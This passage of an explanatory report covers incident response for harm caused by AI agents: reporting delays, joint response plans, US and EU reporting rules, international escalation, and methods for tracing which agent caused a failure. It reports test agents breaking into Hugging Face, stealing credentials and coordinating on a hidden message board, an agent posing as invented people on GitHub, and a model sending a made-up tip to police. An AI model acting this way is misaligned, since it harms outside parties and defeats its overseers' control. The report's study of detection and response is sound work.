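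The agents also worked under unusual conditions. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the test. Agents with achievable tasks might behave better, but AISI saw misconduct even in some runs where the instructions were correct. OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues didn't set out to check OpenAI's claims. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests, or when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

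In every well-documented case, one organisation could stop all the agents involved, so these cases provide no evidence on whether independent operators could coordinate to stop their agents.

### How long affected parties waited

The table gives the main dates in 2026. Those for the police tip, the Medicare portal and Google come from the Mitiga executive's article.

| Case | First unauthorised access or action | Operator noticed | Operator told the affected party | Public disclosure |
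|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| AISI's agents and GitHub | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April or later | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic's model and Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | 84 days after the access | Unclear |
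| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | About four months later |
| Meta's model and another company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Between July and October |

Hugging Face learned who had attacked it nine days after the break-in. OpenAI received the alert that led to the discovery after eight days, then contacted Hugging Face within about a day. If OpenAI had acted fully on the warnings of May and June, the attack might not have happened. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company didn't notice for 72 days. Faster notification rules can't help while the operator doesn't know what its agent has done.

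OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the access to the online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, which the government agency Services Australia runs. This is the longest delay with a precise figure, and it includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to give notice. If OpenAI discovered the access on day 80, the main failure was in monitoring, but if it knew by day 5, the failure was in telling the people affected. These problems have different remedies, so a useful incident report would give the dates of both discovery and notice.

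Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. The Mitiga executive says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. With that retention period, Services Australia would have had six days after the notice to save its earliest records of the access. The companies that Gemini entered in May would already have lost theirs if they first heard of it when Google confirmed the breach. So would any organisation that Anthropic's models entered in April, if it learned of this only from the announcement on 30 July, at least 91 days later. An operator that suspects its agent has entered someone's system could immediately ask the owner to save the logs, and send the full explanation later.

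## Joint response plans and duties to report

A joint response plan is an agreement, made in advance by operators whose agents are likely to interact, about who will do what if those agents cause harm. With a plan, an operator doesn't have to work out during an incident whom to ask when it needs another company to save its logs. Laws and official guidance add duties to report, though most apply to one company at a time.

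### What operators need to agree on beforehand

Each operator should name someone who can be reached at any hour and has the power to stop its agent. A customer-service address isn't enough, especially if an agent reads the messages. Outsiders also need a contact, since they may notice trouble first. In other cases, the operator has to alert the affected organisations. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic's models had entered detected nothing until Anthropic told them. A readiness checklist from SANS, a security training organisation, covers whether a company's plan addresses a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company would owe its own customers.

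A lead coordinator keeps the shared account of the facts and makes sure every task has an owner. The operators should choose the lead by a fixed rule, because a company that volunteers during an incident may seem to be accepting blame. For example, the lead could be the platform where the harm appeared or, if there is no platform, the operator that noticed it first. The lead can leave much of the work to others. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's draft national plan for cyber incidents (CISA, 2025) separates help for the affected systems, pursuit of whoever is behind the incident, intelligence support, and the affected organisation's own response. With a similar division, the travel agency could find the traveller a room while the airline was still examining its agent's records.

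The plan should state which staff may stop which agents and for how long, and who approves a restart. Operators also need a list of each agent's credentials and who can revoke them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop where participants warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services.

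The workshop also discussed evidence. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. Before anyone rebuilds a machine or updates the model, each operator should therefore save its agent's instructions, the model version, the actions the agent tried and the records of the systems it acted on.

Companies will probably share little of this unless they agree on who may see it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for this purpose. Recipients may not share red information with anyone else. They may share amber information with colleagues and clients who need it, green information with the wider security community, and clear information with anyone. The airline could mark its agent's transcript amber and its notice to the traveller clear.

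The operators also have to decide who will inform the people affected, and by when, because otherwise each may leave it to the others. The first message can be short, and a later one can explain the cause.

Disputes about restarting the agents need an answer within minutes or hours, so the operators could let the coordinator decide and review the decision later. Weeks afterwards, an arbitrator can settle who ultimately pays. If one process handles both disputes, an argument over money may keep the traveller's booking frozen.

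Some of these terms belong in contracts. Contracts for AI security tests can already list targets, stop conditions and rules for keeping evidence, but SC Media's commentator says they focus on a single engagement. Irregular, the testing firm involved in several of the 2026 incidents, later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario. The commentator therefore wants clients to be able to find out, months later, whether their tests used a configuration since found to be faulty. The airline has no contract with the traveller's assistant, so the terms between them would have to come from a platform that both use.

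### Lessons from flaws that affect several vendors

Software companies have worked on a similar problem for longer. A flaw in a shared component can expose products from dozens of vendors, and if one vendor publishes its fix early, attackers learn of the flaw while the others' customers are still vulnerable. For such cases, FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) recommends that vendors publish a security contact, build relationships with suppliers and customers in advance, agree on a publication date, and bring in a neutral coordinator when they need one. Everyone keeps the flaw secret under an embargo until the publication date.

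Embargoes with many members are fragile. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about the processor flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out part of the problem from changes to the Linux operating system, and the news came out on 3 January.

Operators of agents can borrow the contact lists, the neutral coordinator and the agreed date for publishing technical details, but a full embargo would be wrong for them. Secrecy can protect users while vendors fix a vulnerability that may not have hurt anyone yet. When agents are already causing harm, it keeps the victims from protecting themselves. The traveller should hear at once that she has lost her hotel night, although the operators might reasonably withhold how to trigger the same conflict until they have fixed it.

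Knowing whom to include is also harder with agents. Vendors can trace a shared component through their products, but an airline can't list every assistant its passengers might use. Vendors also often have weeks or months to prepare, while an incident involving agents may allow only minutes.

Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) recommends that a company's vulnerability disclosure policy define authorised testing, prohibited conduct, reporting channels, legal protection for researchers and disclosure timelines. A similar policy could encourage people to report misbehaving agents, but it wouldn't commit any other company to respond.

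### The US guidance of October 2026

The US government's guidance on agent incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The table lists the ten practices with examples, most of them from a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review.

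| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limit each agent's access; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Keep agents away from monitoring logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Save rejected actions; pause similar agents |
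| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties; 9. Notice to government; 10. Public information | Share timelines and transcripts with victims' responders |

Current monitoring practice falls well short of the guidance. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress the same month that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read.

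The practices deal with control incidents, in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or safeguards the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. The agencies' examples include hacking, unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

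The words "one or more" cover groups of agents, and the agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels. But the traveller's loss wouldn't count as a control incident, because none of the three agents broke a safeguard. An operator could follow all ten practices and still contribute to this kind of shared harm.

The definition also excludes actions caused by an adversary. The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a command an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection) or a hidden trigger someone built into the model (a backdoor). This is partly a division of labour. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident guide to cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, with a possible second part on misuse and malfunction.

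The exclusion is awkward because responders often don't know at first whether an attacker is involved. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it didn't know who was behind it. It is safer to contain the agents and warn the people affected before classifying the incident. Classification is even harder when several agents are involved. If an agent acts on another agent's suggestion, the action seems to count, because neither its operator nor an adversary directed it. But the action seems not to count if the other agent was passing on an attacker's command, and the two cases may look the same to the victim.

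The practices are voluntary, but the lawyers in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

### Notice to affected parties, government and the public

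Under the eighth practice, an organisation notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. In the Hugging Face attack, this would include the owners of the four other services where agents used exposed credentials. The organisation also shares timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders, and passes on lessons to others involved, such as the model's developer and the firm that ran the test. A victim's logs may show what an agent did in the victim's systems, but they won't show what the agent was trying to achieve or where else it sent the data.

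Sharing transcripts can conflict with legal advice. Companies often investigate under a lawyer's direction so that they can keep the findings confidential in a later court case, but they may lose this protection if they give the findings to outsiders. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not address this. One solution is to keep the timeline of events separate from the legal analysis, so that the company can share only the timeline.

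The ninth practice starts with the reports already required by law, including those to CISA and law enforcement. The agencies then invite organisations to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. They want these reports to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to a computer system. Organisations could use such reports to share early warnings, such as OpenAI's discovery in May that its test agents were leaving each other messages.

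According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies' tenth practice is for organisations to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. This leaves much to the company's judgement. A bill in the US Senate would set a firmer rule by requiring large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

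Early publication helps most when the operator can't identify everyone its agents reached, because unknown victims can then check their own systems. But publishing early can also expose a flaw that the system's owner hasn't fixed, so the first statement may have to omit technical details.

### Whether the guidance serves victims

The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the guidance serves AI developers better than their victims. The guidance is mainly for organisations that are training or testing agents, and none of the victims he lists was doing either when the harm occurred.

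The text largely supports his view. It gives developers detailed instructions but mentions victims mainly as people to notify and hear from. This may partly reflect how the practices were developed. ExecutiveGov reports that members of a NIST consortium group gave feedback on them, and MeriTalk describes the group as a place where organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents can discuss incidents. Because the practices are voluntary, they also give victims no right to demand notice or transcripts.

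But the executive overstates his case when he says the guidance doesn't cover victims. Its definition of a control incident includes actions that affect outsiders. The second practice recommends a channel for affected third parties to report incidents, and the eighth is directly about those parties.

He is partly right to criticize how the guidance treats credentials. He points out that the monitoring practice covers the model, its supporting software, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Elsewhere, though, the agencies recommend credential management and limited access. He also notes that they ask developers to revoke only credentials that the developers control. That limit is hard to avoid, since OpenAI can't cancel a key that Hugging Face issued. The victim therefore needs a list of the keys the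 agents took, and the first notice should include it.

The executive advises companies to put notification terms in their contracts with every supplier of agents. This is sensible, but it wouldn't help a company harmed by a stranger's agent.

### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some reports compulsory. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop such systems and market or use them under their own names. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of some critical infrastructure. Providers must tell national authorities about serious incidents, meaning those that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

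- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, ten days if someone died, and two days if critical infrastructure was disrupted. It may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

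In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. They cited pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit agreement. They also found that the draft gave users, researchers and civil society groups no structured way to report incidents.

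The Act itself is broader than the draft they describe. "Directly or indirectly" allows for several causes, and the duty to report requires only a reasonable likelihood that the provider's system was one of them. The more serious obstacle is that when two providers' systems interact, each provider may see only its own system, find no fault in it, and conclude that it has nothing to report. The guidelines could reduce this problem by stating that a probable contribution through interaction is enough to require a report, and by recommending that authorities compare reports from different providers.

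It is unclear whether the final guidelines answer the criticism. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe the guidelines as legally binding, but the duty to report comes from the Act, which the guidelines only interpret.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. In July, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither duty would help the traveller, because booking a flight isn't a high-risk use and a loss of $900 is far from serious harm to property.

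### When an incident needs an international response

Some incidents will be too large or widespread for one country to handle. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* treats this as mainly an institutional problem, because someone has to decide when an incident has become an international emergency and keep governments in contact if normal communications fail.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident. Reviewers first check that AI helped cause the incident and that it isn't in an excluded field, such as military use. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model); and loss of control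 by the developer.

For other incidents, the reviewers group cases that share a root cause and assess their combined harm. They consider whether containment requires action by several countries and whether permanent damage in one country will affect others. They also look for near-misses that reveal a weakness shared by other systems. The outcome is escalation, an alert to other countries, or no international action.

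Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. Grouping was important for harms that look moderate one at a time, such as a mass of non-consensual deepfake images. But they report that the deepfake case wasn't severe enough for escalation in any single category of harm, so its escalation seems to have depended on judgement that the written scale doesn't capture. They selected the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, so the exercise is better evidence of gaps in the wording than of how officials would decide under pressure.

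Existing laws tend to have narrower reporting triggers. According to Gomez and colleagues, most triggers in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI models, require harm to have occurred, and one threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

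Grouping reports by root cause would suit the faults in Irregular's tests, which first looked like separate incidents at several developers. It would work less well for harms like the traveller's, where three agents did different things for different reasons. To notice many such cases, officials would have to group reports by the person, account or market affected.

Other harms have no clear beginning. For these, Gomez and colleagues recommend tracking the usual level of harm and escalating when it changes abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses. This might also catch pricing agents that start to collude, but not if they were already colluding when the monitoring began.

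A government that decides to escalate still needs a way to reach other governments. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day also described an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

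Such a channel is more useful if both sides have agreed which events they must report. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. AI incidents are harder to define, and each government must detect them at home before it can report them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its general emergency system, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. At the time, Chinese authorities were still developing concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning.

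Differing definitions could also cause misunderstandings between governments. Under the US guidance, a control incident may involve a single test agent that breaks its operator's rules and affects nobody outside. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for failures of human oversight with potentially catastrophic consequences. If one government reported every control incident and the other reported only possible catastrophes, the first could easily mistake the other's silence for concealment.

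## How investigators trace which agents caused a harm

The records of the traveller's $900 loss are split between the airline, the travel agency and her own assistant. An investigator has to put the entries in order and then work out which actions affected the loss.

### What a usable record contains

Each entry should identify the agent that acted and the operator behind it. An agent's identifier helps only if someone keeps a register linking it to an operator, much as a number plate is useful because an authority records who owns the car.

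The operators' clocks also have to agree. Suppose the agency's log shows B buying the ticket at 14:02:05, and the airline's log shows A rebooking the traveller at 14:02:10. B seems to have acted before there was a rebooking to find. But if the agency's clock was 20 seconds slow, B bought the ticket 15 seconds after the rebooking and could have found it by checking. Operators can set their clocks from a common source. They can also have each message include a hash of the message it responds to, a short code computed from that message's exact contents. The message that includes the hash must be the later one, whatever the clocks show.

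Origin tags stay attached to a piece of information and record where it came from. In the AI Village experiment, agents treated an empty file as proof that a list of contacts existed. A tag showing that another agent had created the file while looking for the list might have ended the search sooner. The software around the agent has to attach such tags, because a language model can easily drop them when it summarises a document.

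Traces often break where a message passes from one organisation to another. The airline sends the agency a cancellation notice with the airline's reference number. The agency gives the notice a new number, and B's later actions refer only to the new one. Unless one of the companies stored both numbers, the investigator has to match the entries by name and time, which is unreliable if the agency handled hundreds of cancellations that hour. Many companies solve this within their own software by passing one trace number along with every request. For this to work between companies, both have to keep the number and be willing to show each other the entries.

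### What a signature proves

A digital signature makes later changes to a log entry detectable. The operator signs the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If the airline later changes "rebooked" to "offered a rebooking", the check fails.

An airline's agent can sign a false entry, such as "seat confirmed" when there is no seat. The signature also doesn't show when the agent wrote the entry, whether it left out others, or whether someone was using a stolen key. Gaps are easier to notice if every entry contains the hash of the one before it, and harder to hide if the recipient of each message keeps a signed receipt. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single participant can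 rewrite. A blockchain can preserve what an agent reported, but it can't establish that the report was true or that the agent's reasoning was sound.

In open networks, investigators can't rely on identifiers. Zhu and colleagues note that agents there may have no shared identity provider and no way to audit each other. They discuss digital credentials that would work across platforms as one possible basis for trust. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the controls they recommend depend on agent identity standards, which they list as one of several gaps.

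A voluntary identity standard probably wouldn't have helped in the AISI incident on GitHub, because the agent was already posing as several invented people. GitHub would have had to refuse accounts without a verified owner, which would also burden the many people who contribute to public projects.

The law doesn't yet fill this gap. The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duty to keep logs of high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, although Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe the duty as already in force. They argue more convincingly that ordinary logs won't settle a dispute over liability. Engineers designed those logs for debugging, so people can dispute who wrote an entry and where it belongs in the log, and someone could delete entries unnoticed.

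### The but-for test

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred without a particular action. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it can identify several causes of one harm. If A had not rebooked the traveller, or B had not bought the $600 ticket, the traveller would have had only one ticket and wasted no money on a second. All three agents caused the loss of the hotel night, since C cancelled an itinerary only because it found two.

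The airline's original cancellation also passes the test, and the storm that led to it might too, so passing doesn't show that anyone did something wrong.

The but-for test fails when either of two actions would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose B and C both ask the hotel to cancel the traveller's room. The hotel's system collects requests during the day, and at midnight it cancels every room with at least one request. Without B's request, the traveller would still have lost the room because of C's, and vice versa. An investigator who applied the test to each agent separately would therefore clear both, even though their requests together caused the loss.

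### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an account of causation in 2005 that handles such cases, and Halpern revised it in 2015. Du and Chen use the revised version. The investigator writes down the relevant events as variables and the rules for how they affect each other. A set of events is a cause of the harm if changing them would have prevented it, possibly while holding some other events fixed as they actually happened. It must also be the case that no smaller part of the set would pass the same test.

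In the hotel room case, B and C both sent cancellation requests. Under the midnight rule, either request alone was enough for the traveller to lose the room, so removing just one would not have changed the outcome. Removing both would have saved the room, so the two requests together are the cause, and each is part of it.

Now suppose the hotel processes requests immediately. B's request cancels the room at 10:00, so C's request at 10:01 has no effect. This is called preemption. Under the but-for test, B is again not a cause, because without B's request, C's would have cancelled the room a minute later.

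To represent the order, the model needs two more variables. Let p = 1 if B's request actually cancels the room, and q = 1 if C's does. Then:

- p = b
- q = c × (1 − p), so C's request works only if B's hasn't
- L = p + q

In the actual events, b, c, p and L are 1 and q is 0. To test B, the investigator holds q at 0, because C's request didn't cancel the room, and changes b to 0. Then p and L become 0, so B's request is a cause. To test C, the investigator changes c to 0, but p and L stay at 1. No choice of facts to hold fixed changes this, so C's request isn't a cause.

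The model can include an omission, or failure to act, as another variable. Suppose the agency has a review agent that should put suspicious cancellations on hold. Let h = 1 if it orders a hold and 0 if it doesn't, so that L = (p + q) × (1 − h). The review agent did nothing, so h was 0. Changing h to 1 brings L to 0, so the missing hold is also a cause. But many others could also have saved the room, including any hotel employee who happened to look at the booking. To keep the list manageable, Du and Chen count an omission only if the agent or person had a registered duty to act.

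The result depends on which variables the investigator includes. With only b, c and L, the midnight case and the 10:00 case look identical, and C's request would count as part of the cause in both. To tell them apart, the investigator needs the hotel's record of which request took effect, and no causal theory can replace that record if the hotel doesn't keep it.

### The Who&When benchmark

Investigating by hand is slow, so researchers have tried having language models read the logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set for this called Who&When. It contains 184 logs in which teams of agents failed to answer a question, often one that required searching the web. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the logs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours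 marking the responsible agent and step in each log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers.

The responsible step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One agent retrieved a table of popular films, and a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table while comparing two rankings. The agents then answered that the rankings had five films in common, when the correct number was six. The responsible step is the second agent's comparison, although the error became visible only in the final answer.

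Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Going step by step was best for finding the step where the mistake occurred, at 14.2 per cent. These figures come from different methods, though people often quote them together. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

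Results have improved a lot since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one model turns the log into a diagram of which actions relied on which earlier ones. A second model starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards, checking each against the original log. The table shows the percentage of correct attributions when the investigating model didn't know the right answer to the team's question.

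| Method | Agent, algorithm-built teams | Step, algorithm-built teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

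Much of the gain came from the newer model. Opus 5 found 46.4 per cent of the steps for the algorithm-built teams just by reading the whole log, and the diagram added about nine points. The layout of the log mattered more for an older model, Sonnet 4, which improved from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent when Bakish and colleagues grouped each agent's consecutive steps.

Over all 184 logs, Deng and colleagues report 72.3 per cent of agents and 52.7 per cent of steps correct, higher than Bakish and colleagues, whose figures work out at about 69 and 47 per cent. On the hand-built team, *ReCast* (2026) reports 33.3 per cent of steps correct for a method trained on the task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report 35.7 per cent for Opus 5 without any special method. But their percentages suggest that they used only 28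 of the 58 logs, in which case each log changes the result by more than three percentage points.

Finding the right agent is also weak evidence that a model has understood the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of the hand-built team's logs but the right step in only 6.9 per cent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a simple program that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the same team's logs, the program matched GPT-4o at finding steps and beat it at finding agents, by 65.5 to 50.0 per cent. GPT-4o was better at finding steps in the logs of the algorithm-built teams.

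Scores are higher on a newer set, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted one known error into each recorded run. Deng and colleagues found the step with the error in 80.3 per cent of 300 text logs, and *RecordRoute* (2026) reports 67.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 128 cases. But always guessing the last step would be right 49.4 per cent of the time.

More complete logs help too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that nobody could reliably identify the cause in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, because the logs record what agents wrote but not what they received. Their dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with full inputs, settings and tool records. Their best method for reading the logs found the step that caused the failure in 30 per cent of cases with everything available, compared with 17 per cent without the inputs and settings.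 Letting the investigating model re-run parts of the task added another three percentage points.

The two sets also define responsibility differently. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to catch it, TraceElephant labels the checker as responsible, because the team could still have recovered up to that point. Under the Who&When definition, the responsible step is the original invention. A model could therefore get a different score on the same failure depending on the definition used. Each set also allows only one culprit per failure, so neither can represent the two hotel requests.

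An investigator can reasonably use such a model to decide where to look first, but it misses the right step about half the time, so its answer is no basis for an accusation. The tests also involve teams of agents that one developer assembled to answer questions or fix software, and none of the logs covers a harm involving agents with separate operators.

### Audita

Du and Chen designed Audita, a system for tracing causes among agents, robots and human supervisors whose companies may blame each other. It combines signed records, the revised Halpern–Pearl account of causation and re-execution.

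Every message includes its author's signature, the hashes of the messages that led to it, and its intended effect, such as moving a robot arm. At regular intervals, a recorder computes one hash covering all recent messages and the previous hash. The manufacturer, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator each keep a copy, so nobody can rewrite the history without the others noticing.

After an accident, the investigator defines the harm exactly, for example as a robot coming closer to a worker than the safety limit. The software follows the citations backwards to collect every message that led to the harm. It drops any command whose intended effect never reached the outcome, such as the 10:01 request to the hotel. It then searches the remaining actions and omissions for minimal sets of causes.

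Finally, the software re-runs the incident with each proposed cause removed. It reports a cause only if removing that cause lowers the risk of harm by at least a set margin. Each agent gets a grade from 0 to 1 for its part in causing the harm. If two agents each did something that would have caused the harm on its own, each gets one half. Audita finds an agent at fault only if that agent's own recorded conduct also broke a registered duty.

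Du and Chen tested this in two settings. In the first, a team of language-model agents (a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier) worked on school maths problems with deliberately inserted faults. The aggregator had a duty to combine the solvers' answers correctly. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, so naming only the solver would have left out the aggregator's part in the failure.

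The second setting, CulpaBench, is a simulated factory with more than 1,000 incidents modelled on 42 public reports of robot accidents. The table shows the average error in each method's grades. Shapley values, one of the comparison methods, average an agent's effect over different combinations of the other agents.

| Method | Maths team | Simulated factory |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
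| Removing one action at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

On the maths team, Audita without its duties did no better than removing one action at a time, so its advantage there came from the duties rather than the causal theory. Du and Chen also calculated the correct grades using the same duties and theory, which favours Audita. The perfect score in the factory mainly shows that the software applies its definition correctly, and doesn't show that people or courts would accept the definition. With a smaller language model, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita on the maths problems (0.041 against 0.111).

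The result for accidents without a culprit is more useful to investigators. In 300 simulated cases where nobody was responsible, Audita named no one. The language models that were given the logs named someone every time, although their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. They also often missed failures to act. In 74 further incidents, a robot struck a worker because nobody had ordered it to halt. The models blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the instructions listed the party that had failed to give the order as a possible answer.

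Du and Chen also attacked the records. When they forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis attributed the harm to an innocent agent in all 450 trials. In the signed version, the forgeries failed the signature check and the result didn't change. Signatures couldn't prevent deletion, but Audita reports a range of possible grades when entries are missing, and the range always contained the correct one.

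A dishonest agent with a valid key is harder to deal with. It can behave well until it receives a message from a chosen victim, then cause harm and cite that message. Removing the message would prevent the harm, so an honest re-run identifies the victim as a cause, as happened in all 600 simulated attempts. But Audita never found the victim at fault, because the victim had broken no duty, and it also identified the attacker.

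These protections assume that investigators can re-run the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. The attack on Hugging Face would have violated at least the second assumption, because the agents used a hidden message board. They also stole credentials, which suggests that signing keys might not have been safe either. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita blamed no innocent agent but missed part of the responsibility.

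Computing time is another limit, as it doubles with each added candidate cause and reaches about a second at eight. The method doesn't cover harms that build up gradually, such as slowly rising prices. Du and Chen haven't tried it on physical robots or on agents in commercial use. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run, a reduced version found the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, slightly fewer than each of the three methods in which a language model reads the log.

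Operators would also have to agree on the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, not the causal facts, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. In the traveller's case, B is at fault if it had a duty to check the airline's record before buying. If it had no such duty, Audita would list B as a cause without finding it at fault.

### Why replay is difficult

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that investigators can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it by reading a finished log. It proposes that they restore the agent to an earlier moment, change one thing it sees, and let it continue. Only a few of the 41 studies of agent failures reviewed in the paper had done this.

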